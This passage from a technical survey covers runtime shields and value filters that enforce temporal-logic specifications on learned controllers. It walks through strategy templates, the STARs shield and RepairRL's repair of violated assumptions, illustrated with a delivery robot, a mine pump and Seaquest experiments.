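G(*q* U *r*) ≡ (*q* U *r*) ∧ X G(*q* U *r*),

which means that the controller has to complete one "until" now and then face the same task again from the next step. Maximizing the value can postpone any of these arrivals forever, so the policy gives each one its own witness time. If there are several goals, it pursues them in a fixed order and starts again after the last, like the counter in a GR(1) controller. With the door always open, the robot gets a new timer of 2 each time it returns to the dock.

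The method of So and colleagues does not cover every temporal-logic formula. It can handle FG *a* ∧ GF *b*, which can be rewritten as F G(*a* U (*a* ∧ *b*)), but not G(*a* ∨ F(*b* ∧ F *c*)), which has no equivalent in the form the method requires.

### What a value filter guarantees

The same values can also supervise a nominal policy. Let h be the history so far, and let Q(h, a) be the best score that the controller can still achieve after taking action a. A score of zero or more means that the run satisfies the specification. The filter of So and colleagues works as follows:

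- If Q(h, a) ≥ 0 for the nominal policy's action a, let it through.
- Otherwise, replace it with an action that has the highest Q.

They prove two theorems about this filter.

**The specification stays satisfiable.** If some action after h has Q ≥ 0, the filter outputs such an action, whatever the nominal policy proposes.

**The specification is satisfied under a further condition.** If the specification is satisfiable at the start, and every trace on which the value never falls below zero satisfies it, then every trace of the filtered system satisfies it for any nominal policy.

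The further condition holds if the specification contains no "until", or if every "until" has a deadline. "Eventually" counts as an "until", since F φ means "true until φ", so the two-state task does not qualify. If failure scores −1 instead of 0, the filter lets a policy stay in state 0 forever, because the value never becomes negative.

Suppose the robot has to deliver within ten steps and the door is always open. The filter lets it wait at the dock for eight steps and then sends it to the junction, because waiting longer would make Q negative. The value has to account for the elapsed time, because if the filter recomputed it from the robot's position alone, every step would restart the deadline and the robot could wait forever.

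If the values depend on the whole history, the further condition means that the specification is a safety property among the traces the system can produce. If every prefix of such a trace can still be completed successfully, the trace itself must satisfy the specification. Deadlines achieve this because they turn "eventually" into a safety property. The condition can also hold without a deadline if the system cannot delay. For example, a particle that moves upwards at a constant speed cannot keep a box ahead of it within reach forever without entering the box.

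### Two demonstrations

So and colleagues tested the filter on a grid with two agents that can each stay in place or move one square per step. The agents must reach a worksite within 60 steps, but only after fetching their gear, and must eventually stay there. They must also get a key before passing through any doors, keep visiting some wood and a saw, and avoid walls. They must always stay exactly two squares apart, so that they neither collide nor lose contact.

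In two tests, the first agent's nominal policy ignored this specification and went for coffee or tea, while the second agent's policy pursued the full specification. The agents completed the task in both tests with the filter for the full specification. They stayed safe but deadlocked when the filter covered only the safety rules.

The other demonstration used a Crazyflie, a small quadcopter, with a shorter version of the specification and a nominal policy that only tried to reach the worksite. The drone crashed without a filter and got trapped with the safety-only filter. The flight succeeded only with the filter for the full specification.

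The tests are very small. So and colleagues show individual runs and report no success rates. The drone followed a grid model, and a separate low-level controller flew it from cell to cell. Both specifications contain recurring goals without deadlines, so the deadline rule does not guarantee that the filter enforces those goals. In the grid, both agents can stand still, so once they are in the worksite they could put off the next visit to the wood or the saw forever without the filter intervening. The successful grid runs therefore also depended on the second agent's policy, which was already pursuing those goals.

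## Shields that force progress

A winning-region shield lets the delivery robot wait at the dock D forever, because no single wait puts the goal out of reach. A shield that forces progress has to rule out waiting forever. Ideally it would forbid nothing else, so the robot could wait for any finite time before leaving, but no list of allowed moves can express that condition.

### Why no strategy is the most permissive

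A shield can force the robot to make deliveries by limiting how many times it may wait. Any fixed limit works, but a higher limit always allows more behavior, and a shield that allowed everything allowed under some limit would let the robot wait forever. There is therefore no most permissive shield that forces progress, although there is a most permissive shield for safety.

*Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024) lists several ways around the problem. For example, a most permissive strategy exists among strategies without memory. But without memory or randomness, the robot can keep delivering only by going to the junction J every time and always trying to cross, so it can never wait. Another approach lets the system go round a losing loop at most twice.

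### Strategy templates

A different solution is to put conditions on the whole run. The requirement "G infinitely often" is itself such a condition, and nothing could be more permissive, but it gives a controller no guidance about what to do at the dock. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, break it down into conditions on individual moves. A strategy template has three parts:

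| Part | Condition | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe edge *e* | never take *e* | G ¬*e* |
| Co-live edge *e* | take *e* only finitely often | FG ¬*e* |
| Live group *H* | if the run visits a source of *H* infinitely often, take edges from *H* infinitely often | GF *source*(*H*) → GF *H* |

The source of an edge is the state where it starts. A template is winning if every strategy that follows it wins from every state in the winning region.

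The original algorithm treats the environment as an opponent, and Phalakarn and colleagues extend the method to games with random moves. Suppose again that the door opens with probability 0.2 at each step. The robot's template then comes from working backwards from the goal:

1. The almost-sure winning region is {D, J, G}. The moves from D to the shortcut S and from J to the trap T leave it, so they are unsafe.
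2. An attempt to cross leads either to G or back to J, so it has a chance of success and costs nothing if it fails. The move "cross" at J forms the first live group.
3. From D, the only move that gets closer to the goal is the one to J. It forms the second live group.

There are no co-live edges. A run that obeys these conditions stays in {D, J, G}, so it visits D or J infinitely often. If it keeps visiting D, it must keep going to J, and if it keeps visiting J, it must keep trying to cross. With infinitely many attempts, the robot almost surely makes infinitely many deliveries. It may still wait at D or turn back at J any finite number of times between attempts.

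If the designer also required the robot to eventually stop turning back at the junction, the move from J to D would become a co-live edge. The robot could use it any finite number of times, but not infinitely often.

For this robot, the template excludes no winning run, because the robot can keep delivering safely only by repeatedly going to J and crossing. Other templates exclude some winning strategies. In an example from the template paper, a player at *a* can go straight to the goal *d* or go to *b*, where the opponent sends it either to *d* or back to *a*. The template requires the player to take the direct move infinitely often if it keeps visiting *a*. Another winning strategy is to try *b* first and take the direct move only after the opponent has sent the player back to *a*. If the opponent always sends the player to *d* instead, the player keeps reaching the goal without ever taking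 the direct move, which violates the template.

In the worst case, computing a template takes no longer than computing an ordinary strategy, up to a constant factor. For a recurring goal, the time is at most proportional to the number of states times the number of edges. To turn a template into a strategy, Anand and colleagues delete the unsafe and co-live edges, then cycle through the remaining edges at each state. The delivery robot would wait at D on one visit and go to J on the next, and at J it would alternate between turning back and crossing.

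### How STARs changes the probabilities

STARs, short for Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields, uses a template to supervise a nominal policy that assigns a probability to each action. Let π(*a*) be the probability that the policy gives to action *a*. The shield first computes a score for each action:

- If *a* is unsafe, the score is 0.
- If *a* is co-live, the score is π(*a*) − γ · (the number of times the run has used *a*).
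- If *a* is in a live group, the score is π(*a*) + γ · (the number of visits to the group's sources since the run last used an action from the group).
- Otherwise, the score is π(*a*).

The enforcement parameter γ determines how quickly the shield reacts. The shield replaces negative scores with 0 and scales the scores to add up to 1. It then removes every action whose scaled score is at or below a threshold θ and rescales the rest.

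Suppose that, once the shield has forbidden the shortcut, the policy makes the robot stay at D with probability 0.9 and go to J with probability 0.1. Let γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05. After the robot has stayed at D *n* times in a row, the share of "go" is (0.1 + 0.1*n*)/(1 + 0.1*n*).

| Neglected visits | Probability of staying | Probability of going |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
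| 170 | 0 | 1 |

After 170 neglected visits, the share of "stay" has fallen to 0.9/18 = 0.05, so the threshold removes it and the robot has to go. The counter then resets to zero.

In practice the robot leaves much sooner. The probability that it waits ten times in a row is 1% with the shield and 35% without it. The threshold makes a very likely departure certain and limits the delay. In the full version of the paper, Anand and colleagues prove that for templates with only live groups, no counter exceeds the larger of 1 and (1/θ − 1)/γ. Here that bound is 190, slightly more than 170 because it also covers a policy that always stays.

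With θ = 0.05, changing γ has the following effect at the dock:

| γ | Average waits if the policy stays with probability 0.9 | Average waits if the policy always stays | Most waits possible under any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no shield | 9 | never leaves | no limit |
| 0.01 | 6.1 | 14.3 | 1,900 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 190 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 19 |

Delays multiply when the robot has to pass through several live groups. If a policy always chooses to stay at D and to turn back at J, then with γ = 0.1 the robot could turn back at J 190 times, with up to 190 waits at D before each trip. Its first attempt at the door could therefore come after more than 36,000 steps. The average is about 34 steps, and no other policy has a longer average.

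The formula fails if the policy gives probability 1 to an unsafe action, since no action then has a positive score when the counters are at zero. Adding a small probability to every action first fixes this. For example, if the policy always picks the shortcut, a safety shield with "stay" as its fixed replacement would hold the robot at the dock forever. If the designer adds 0.001 to each action's probability, STARs sends the robot to J with probability one half on the first visit and with certainty on the second.

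### What the theorems guarantee

The correctness theorem applies to a finite MDP whose transition graph is known, even if the transition probabilities are unknown. The nominal policy must give every action a positive probability, and both γ and θ must be positive. Every run of the shielded policy from the winning region then follows the template, so it meets the specification. The guarantee covers every parity condition, and therefore all of linear temporal logic.

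The theorem has a sure and an almost-sure version. The delivery robot needs the almost-sure one, because its sure winning region is empty.

The theorem also assumes fixed parameters. An operator who kept lowering γ as fast as the counter rose could postpone the trip to J forever. Keeping γ above some positive minimum prevents this.

Anand and colleagues measure interference in two ways, the first of which concerns finite histories. For any length *l* and any ε > 0, γ and θ can be chosen so that every history of length *l* that begins some successful run loses at most ε of its probability. For example, without the shield, the robot's policy waits ten times in a row with probability 0.35. The shield lowers this to 0.23 with γ = 0.01 and to 0.33 with γ = 0.001. The result holds only for a fixed length. Over an infinite run, the shield must change the outcome, because otherwise it could not make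 the robot move when its policy would wait forever.

The second measure is the average interference over the whole run. Interference at each step is a bounded weight times the distance between the original and shielded probabilities. In the example, that distance is 0.3 after five neglected visits. With suitable parameters, the designer can make the expected average as small as desired, but only if the template has no unsafe or co-live edges. This condition is needed because a policy that keeps choosing the shortcut must be corrected every time, however small γ is. The designer can often meet it by training the policy inside the winning region from the start.

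A similar result holds for reward. If every state is in the winning region, suitable parameters keep the discounted reward within ε of the nominal policy's. For the average reward, the controller must also be able to return to the goal from every state in the graph. With a recurring goal, it is enough that every state is reachable from every other. The delivery robot meets both conditions once S, T and the pit are removed from its graph.

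A policy with near-optimal reward may deliver very rarely. For example, if the robot earns 1 for each step it waits at the dock and nothing otherwise, the policy that maximizes reward never delivers.

| γ | θ | Average reward per step | Average steps per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.66 | about 150 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.98 | about 80,000 |

In the second row, the limit on consecutive waits is about a billion. Both settings satisfy "G infinitely often".

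Another theorem guarantees how often the system is in a goal state, provided that the conditions of the reward theorem hold and the controller can win surely. For any fraction up to one divided by the number of states, some choice of parameters makes every run spend at least that fraction of its time in goal states. This may not hold if a door opens at random, because the frequency then also depends on how often the door opens.

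### Tests on grids, kitchens and a lunar lander

In a strongly connected graph, a policy that gives every action a positive probability visits the goal infinitely often with probability 1, even without a shield. But the visits can be extremely rare. If the delivery robot stays at D with probability 0.999 and turns back at J with probability 0.999, it tries the door about once in a million steps.

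The FactoryBot experiments therefore measured how often a robot reached its goal and how much reward it gave up. Anand and colleagues generated 383 square grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells, random walls, a goal region and a separate reward region. The two regions were far apart in 189 grids (0.7 to 0.9 times the side length) and close together in 194 (0.1 to 0.2 times). The nominal policy maximized average reward and ignored the goal. Each run started from a random position and lasted 100,000 steps.

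Raising γ made the visits more frequent and lowered the reward, and both effects were stronger when the regions were far apart. At similar levels of reward, STARs reached the goal much more often than a naive method that added random exploration to the nominal policy, because STARs steered the robot there. Even with more exploration, the naive method rarely reached the goal. The comparison shows that directing the interference helps, but the baseline is weak.

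The scaling experiments used Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents cook together. The shield had to make the agents keep producing soups that met extra requirements. The game graphs had 68,000 to 2.2 million states. Computing a shield took up to about an hour and was done once, before deployment.

The third test did not require a known transition graph. The simulated lunar lander had eight state variables, but the shield used only a 60 × 60 grid of positions and assumed that each action moves the lander by one cell. The nominal policy had learned to land safely anywhere, and the shield had to bring the lander down on a randomly placed pad. The safety shield used for comparison was meant to keep the lander from leaving the area or landing off the pad.

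| Shield | Landed on the pad, out of 200 runs | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The 87% success rate required a good choice of γ. The correctness theorem does not apply because the grid does not describe the lander's real motion, and 13% of the runs missed the pad. The result is still encouraging for systems too complex to model exactly, since even a crude map was enough to steer the policy most of the time.

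### When "eventually" is too late

The closest earlier method, runtime optimization, builds a shield by solving a game with two penalties, one for changing the controller's actions and one for poor performance. The designer sets their weights in advance. If the penalty for changing actions is weighted too heavily, the shield with the lowest total penalty never intervenes. In one traffic-light simulation, this happened once that penalty carried about half the weight. With better weights, the method can restore progress. When a learned controller left a main road on red, the shield got traffic moving again by changing the controller's actions 20 times.

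STARs forces progress for every positive γ, so a poor choice of γ affects the delay but not the guarantee. Anand and colleagues add that the earlier shield does not use the policy's probabilities and cannot adapt when the specification or the graph changes. They could not compare the two methods experimentally because the earlier tool was not publicly available.

Liveness guarantees set no deadline, so a guarantee that the robot will eventually deliver a parcel may be worthless to someone who needs it today. Anand and colleagues respond by letting the operator change γ during the run. The operator can keep γ low during ordinary work and raise it when an alarm sounds or the battery runs low. If the nominal policy maximizes discounted reward, the operator can serve both reward and liveness by starting with a low γ, while rewards count most, and raising it later.

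In the dock example, a robot that has waited five times with γ = 0.01 goes to J with probability 0.14. Raising γ to 1 immediately increases this probability to 0.85, and raising it to 19 makes the move certain. γ has no effect right after the robot has used the live action, because it multiplies a counter that is then zero. With γ = 19 and θ = 0.05, the robot can therefore wait once at D before each trip to J and turn back once at J before each attempt to cross.

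A high γ can limit the robot's own hesitation to a short time, but it cannot make the door open. Even a robot that never hesitates has only an 87% chance of delivering within ten steps. The operator also has to raise γ early enough, and the theorems give no rule for when. If a late delivery counts as a failure, the designer should put the deadline into the specification. Synthesis can then establish whether the robot can meet it, and with what probability.

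## Repairing a specification when an assumption fails

A guarantee that depends on an assumption lapses when the assumption is false. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system designed for up to 100 planes arriving at once. If a 101st plane arrives, the system meets its specification whatever it does next, so a synthesized controller may stop serving planes altogether. The strict reading of GR(1) helps only a little, because it requires the controller to follow its safety rules only until the environment breaks one of the safety rules assumed of it.

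Suppose the delivery robot's specification assumes that the door never stays shut for more than one step, and guarantees a delivery within three steps of each start from the dock. If the door then stays shut for two steps, the designer has to weaken the assumption, for example to "never more than two steps". This makes the three-step deadline unrealizable, so the designer also has to extend the deadline to four steps. If the specification had required only that deliveries continue forever, with no deadline, weakening the assumption would have been enough. It therefore makes sense to weaken the assumption first, check whether the task is still realizable, and change the guarantees only if it is not.

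### Adding assumptions at design time

Before deployment, the usual problem is an unrealizable specification, and the usual repair is to add an assumption. The method of Alur and colleagues derives candidates from a counterstrategy, the environment strategy that defeats every controller:

1. Reduce the counterstrategy to a graph of its states.
2. Find patterns that hold on every run through the graph, such as "from some point on, the run stays in these states" or "the run visits this state at some point".
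3. Rewrite the patterns using environment variables that the designer suspects, and negate them. Each negation is a GR(1) assumption that rules out the counterstrategy.
4. Add one of these assumptions and solve the game again. If the environment still wins, repeat with its new counterstrategy, up to a depth that the designer sets.

For the delivery robot, the counterstrategy keeps the door shut forever. It fits the pattern "from some point on, the door is shut", and negating that pattern gives the assumption that the door is open infinitely often. It also fits "the door is shut at some point", whose negation is "the door is never shut". Either assumption makes the task realizable, but the second excludes far more behavior. According to *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019), methods of this kind usually look for the weakest sufficient assumption.

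*Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (2016) uses the same loop but finds candidates by logical interpolation. The method computes a formula that follows from a description of one behavior in the counterstrategy and contradicts the guarantees. The negation of this formula becomes the new assumption.

Adding a false assumption can make a specification realizable. In the earlier example with requests and grants, the controller needs the "clear" signal to be off for two steps in a row, infinitely often. Alur and colleagues list three repairs that their algorithm found, and two of them imply that "clear" never comes on. The third assumes that requests pause infinitely often and that, whenever there is no request, "clear" is off at that step and the next. The algorithm discards assumptions that contradict the rest of the specification, since a contradiction would make any task trivially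 realizable. The user has to check whether the real environment satisfies the remaining assumptions, because the algorithm cannot.

A false assumption can be worse than none. If the designer wrongly assumes that the shortcut always leads to the goal, synthesis succeeds, but the controller may send the robot down the shortcut on its first trip, where it could fall into the pit. Without the assumption, the tool would have reported that no controller exists, and the robot would not have been sent out.

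### Tolerating violations and learning new skills

Some designers prepare for violations in advance. Bloem and colleagues describe k-resilient controllers, which still meet their guarantees if at most k violations of the safety assumptions occur between sufficiently long violation-free periods. Another method adds recovery moves to a finished controller. These moves cover violations after which the controller can still meet its guarantees if the environment satisfies the assumptions again. Neither method handles violations beyond those the designer allowed for.

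Giving the robot a new ability may also make it possible to keep the goal. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) describes a robot that has to get from an assembly area to a loading area without sharing a region with an obstacle. The robot plans to go through an aisle, assuming the obstacle stays in the walkway. When the obstacle moves into the aisle, the program relaxes the assumption and finds that the task is now unrealizable. It then creates a new skill, driving through the walkway, and synthesizes a new strategy.

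An earlier method would have asked the user to assume that the obstacle keeps leaving the aisle, and the robot would have waited. Meng and Kress-Gazit's program cannot change certain "hard" assumptions while it looks for skills. If it finds no suitable skill, it reports failure and leaves the goal unchanged.

### How RepairRL works

RepairRL, the system of Georgescu and colleagues, repairs the specification of a shield while a learned policy is running. It uses a winning-region shield, which keeps the goal attainable but does not force the policy to pursue it. The repair procedure builds on one that Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues presented in *Adapting specifications for reactive controllers* (2023). It works as follows:

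1. A monitor checks every step against the safety assumptions. If one fails, the program pauses the policy and saves the run so far as the violating trace.
2. A learner weakens the assumptions until they permit that trace. It uses inductive logic programming, which finds logical rules that fit given examples.
3. Spectra checks whether the original guarantees are still realizable.
4. If they are not, Spectra produces a counterstrategy, and the learner weakens the guarantees so that this behavior no longer violates them. This step repeats until the specification is realizable.
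5. Spectra computes the new winning region, and the policy continues under the new shield.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the new specification is realizable, that its assumptions permit the violating trace, and that the repair only weakens assumptions and guarantees. They also state that the current state always lies in the new winning region, so the policy can continue without interruption.

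Repairing a specification protects against future violations of an assumption, but it protects against the current one only if the violation becomes apparent before it does any damage. Suppose the robot's specification assumes that the door opens infinitely often and that the shortcut is safe, and the robot takes the shortcut and falls into the pit. The learner weakens the second assumption to "the shortcut leads to the goal or the pit". The task is still realizable from the dock by way of the door, so no guarantee has to change, but no strategy can help the robot now that it is in the pit.

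### The mine pump

The first test case is a pump that has to keep a mine from flooding. Pumping while methane is present could cause an explosion. The specification has two rules for the controller and two main assumptions (Y means "at the previous step"):

| Part | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | pump one step after high water | G(*highwater* → X *pump*) |
| Guarantee | do not pump one step after methane | G(*methane* → X ¬*pump*) |
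| Assumption | two pumping steps in a row bring the water down | G((Y *pump* ∧ *pump*) → X ¬*highwater*) |
| Assumption | high water and methane never coincide | G(¬*highwater* ∨ ¬*methane*) |

If high water and methane occur together, the pump has to be both on and off at the next step. RepairRL drops the last assumption, which makes the guarantees unrealizable, so it weakens the first guarantee to G((*highwater* ∧ ¬*methane*) → X *pump*). The pump then stays off while there is methane.

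Georgescu and colleagues also consider the goal that high water always clears eventually. As long as high water and methane cannot coincide, the original rules already ensure this, because two steps of high water force two steps of pumping. Once they can coincide, the goal is unrealizable, since the environment can keep both present forever.

The specification needs the assumption GF(¬*methane* ∧ X ¬*methane*), which means that two consecutive methane-free steps occur infinitely often. Assuming only that methane is absent infinitely often is too weak, because it could disappear for just one step at a time. The pump could then run for only one step at a time, and in the model the water is guaranteed to fall only after two consecutive steps of pumping. If the water is still high during a two-step methane-free window, the repaired rule forces the pump to run for both steps. The shield then enforces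 the goal as long as such windows keep recurring.

This is a liveness assumption, so the monitor cannot detect when it fails. The monitor can warn an operator after a long wait, but the warning does not trigger a repair.

### Results for the mine pump

In the experiment, methane and high water never coincided during training but could in deployment. The rewards penalized high water, switching the pump and using electricity at expensive times. Most agents used DQN, a standard form of deep Q-learning. Each learner trained for 200,000 steps with ten random seeds, and the researchers then tested it for 20 episodes. Success meant obeying both repaired guarantees throughout an episode.

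| Controller | Success in training | Success in deployment | Reward in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | 1.00 | 0.00 | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1,018 |
| DQN, no shield | 0.00 | 0.00 | −672 |
| DQN, static shield for both guarantees | 1.00 | 0.00 | −747 |
| DQN, adaptive shield | 1.00 | 1.00 | −765 |
| CPO | 1.00 | 0.01 | −780 |
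| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.00 | 0.01 | −691 |

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are constrained learning methods that train a policy to keep violations rare but do not block any actions. Whenever the static shield's two rules conflicted, it let the policy's action through, and the policy ran the pump despite the methane. These conflicts were rare, but one bad step is enough to fail an episode.

The adaptive shield's perfect score is close to what the theory predicts, because the test measures exactly the rules the repaired shield enforces. The reward is more informative. The adaptive agent earned nearly as much as the agent with the static shield, and much more than the fixed controller for the repaired specification. No learner had the repaired shield from the start, so the experiment does not show how much the delay in learning about the problem hurt performance.

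### Results for Seaquest

The second experiment used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumed that a submerged submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step. In deployment, it used two per step once the supply fell to 48 of 64 units. The shielded agents used PPO, another standard learning algorithm. Training lasted 10 million steps with five seeds. Rewards are averages, with standard errors given where they matter most.

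| Agent | Reward in training | Reward in deployment | Success in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no shield | 142 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| PPO, simple shield that ignores depth | 377 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| PPO, static shield | 224 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| PPO, shield repaired in advance | 262 | 75.6 ± 13.9 | 1.00 |
| PPO, adaptive shield | 225 | 58.8 ± 20.4 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 20 | 20.0 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20 | 22.5 ± 12.4 | 1.00 |

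The static shield failed because it let the submarine go too deep to get back. The constrained learners never ran out of oxygen but earned very little. With only five seeds and such large errors, the adaptive shield's lead over PPO-Lagrangian is suggestive at best. The same is true of the gap between the adaptive shield and the one repaired in advance.

Success here means only that the submarine never ran out of oxygen. The specification also had four recurring goals, to rescue divers at each of four depths, and the repair deleted the goals for the two deepest. This fits the specification, which assumes that the faster rate never ends once it starts. At that rate, a full tank lasts 32 steps, but a trip to the third depth and back takes 34. The score did not count the two remaining rescue goals, because the shield does not enforce them, so a submarine that stayed near the surface and rescued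 nobody would have scored 1.00.

### Choosing among possible repairs

RepairRL returns a single repair, which may not be the best one. In September 2026, three of its developers addressed this in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*. Their main example is an arbiter that grants two devices access to a bus and must not grant access while it is inactive. The specification assumes that the arbiter is always active. When this assumption failed, the procedure of Buckworth and colleagues removed both the assumption and the rule against granting access while inactive. Weakening the assumption to say that the arbiter is active infinitely often would have been enough, and would have preserved every guarantee.

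The new method can weaken a formula in three ways. It can add a condition under which the rule applies, add another way to satisfy the rule, or turn "always" into "eventually" or "infinitely often". It searches through many combinations and ranks the realizable results by two principles:

- If the assumptions are equivalent, prefer the stronger guarantees.
- If the guarantees are equivalent, prefer the stronger assumptions.

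The second principle is the opposite of the usual one at design time. The reason for it is that a single violating trace gives little information about what else the environment may do. If the program weakens the assumptions more than the trace requires, it may weaken them in the wrong direction. It must then weaken them again at the next violation, and the combined result may be too weak to support the original guarantees.

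However, a controller with stronger assumptions loses its guarantees in more situations. The principle therefore makes most sense if the next repair can follow quickly, but this method is slow. For the mine pump, which has only three Boolean variables, it generated more than 4,500 candidate specifications. The paper recommends using the method in advance to prepare repairs for failures the designer can foresee.

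The researchers compared the new method on five small case studies with a baseline that deletes the violated assumptions and then as few guarantees as possible. The new method's result ranked higher in all five. In three, the baseline had to delete a guarantee, while the new method reportedly preserved them all. In the other two, both preserved all the guarantees, but the new method kept stronger assumptions.

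The mine pump is one of the three, and its repair is dangerous. The learned specification keeps the rule to pump after high water, but relaxes the methane rule so that the pump may run when methane and high water are both present. It also assumes that the pump is never on when both are present, even though the controller switches the pump on.

Suppose high water and methane appear together. If the controller leaves the pump off, the environment can remove both at the next step, and the rules then require the pump to be both on and off. If the controller starts the pump immediately, the assumption fails and the controller has no further obligations. The controller can therefore win only by pumping while methane is present. The repair leaves the text of the guarantees unchanged but adds an assumption that the controller has to break. A test for well-separation should detect this problem. RepairRL's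 repair ranks lower by the two principles, but it keeps the pump off.

### Who may drop a goal

When high water and methane coincide, logic alone cannot determine which rule should be relaxed. The baseline method finds two equally small repairs. One lets the pump run all the time, and the other lets it stay off forever. An engineer knows that an explosion is worse than a flooded mine, but the formulas do not include this. The September paper therefore treats guarantees that cannot be ranked by strength as equally good and leaves the choice to a stakeholder who knows the domain.

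RepairRL changes the specification without human approval, but it produces a readable record of what it removed, so an operator can object afterwards. In Seaquest, the record shows that the submarine no longer has to rescue divers at two depths. In a real rescue, the operator would probably want to make that decision, or at least know about it before the submarine turned back.

There may be no time to consult a person during a repair. RepairRL pauses the policy while it makes one, which does no harm in a game, but a real submarine would keep using oxygen. The designer therefore has to decide before deployment which guarantees a repair may never weaken, in what order it may give up the others, and what the system should do while it waits for a person. Alrajeh, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde take a related approach in *Adapting Requirements Models to Varying Environments*. Their method changes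 the detailed requirements but keeps one or more higher goals that do not depend on the environment, and it prefers the cheapest changes. The September paper points out that ranking every guarantee in advance may be unrealistic for a large industrial system, because the people who set the priorities may not understand the low-level rules.

The designer also has to decide when to restore a dropped goal. RepairRL's repairs only weaken the specification, so a single faulty sensor reading could remove a goal permanently. If the cause is temporary, someone has to restore the original specification and check that the system can still meet it from its current state.
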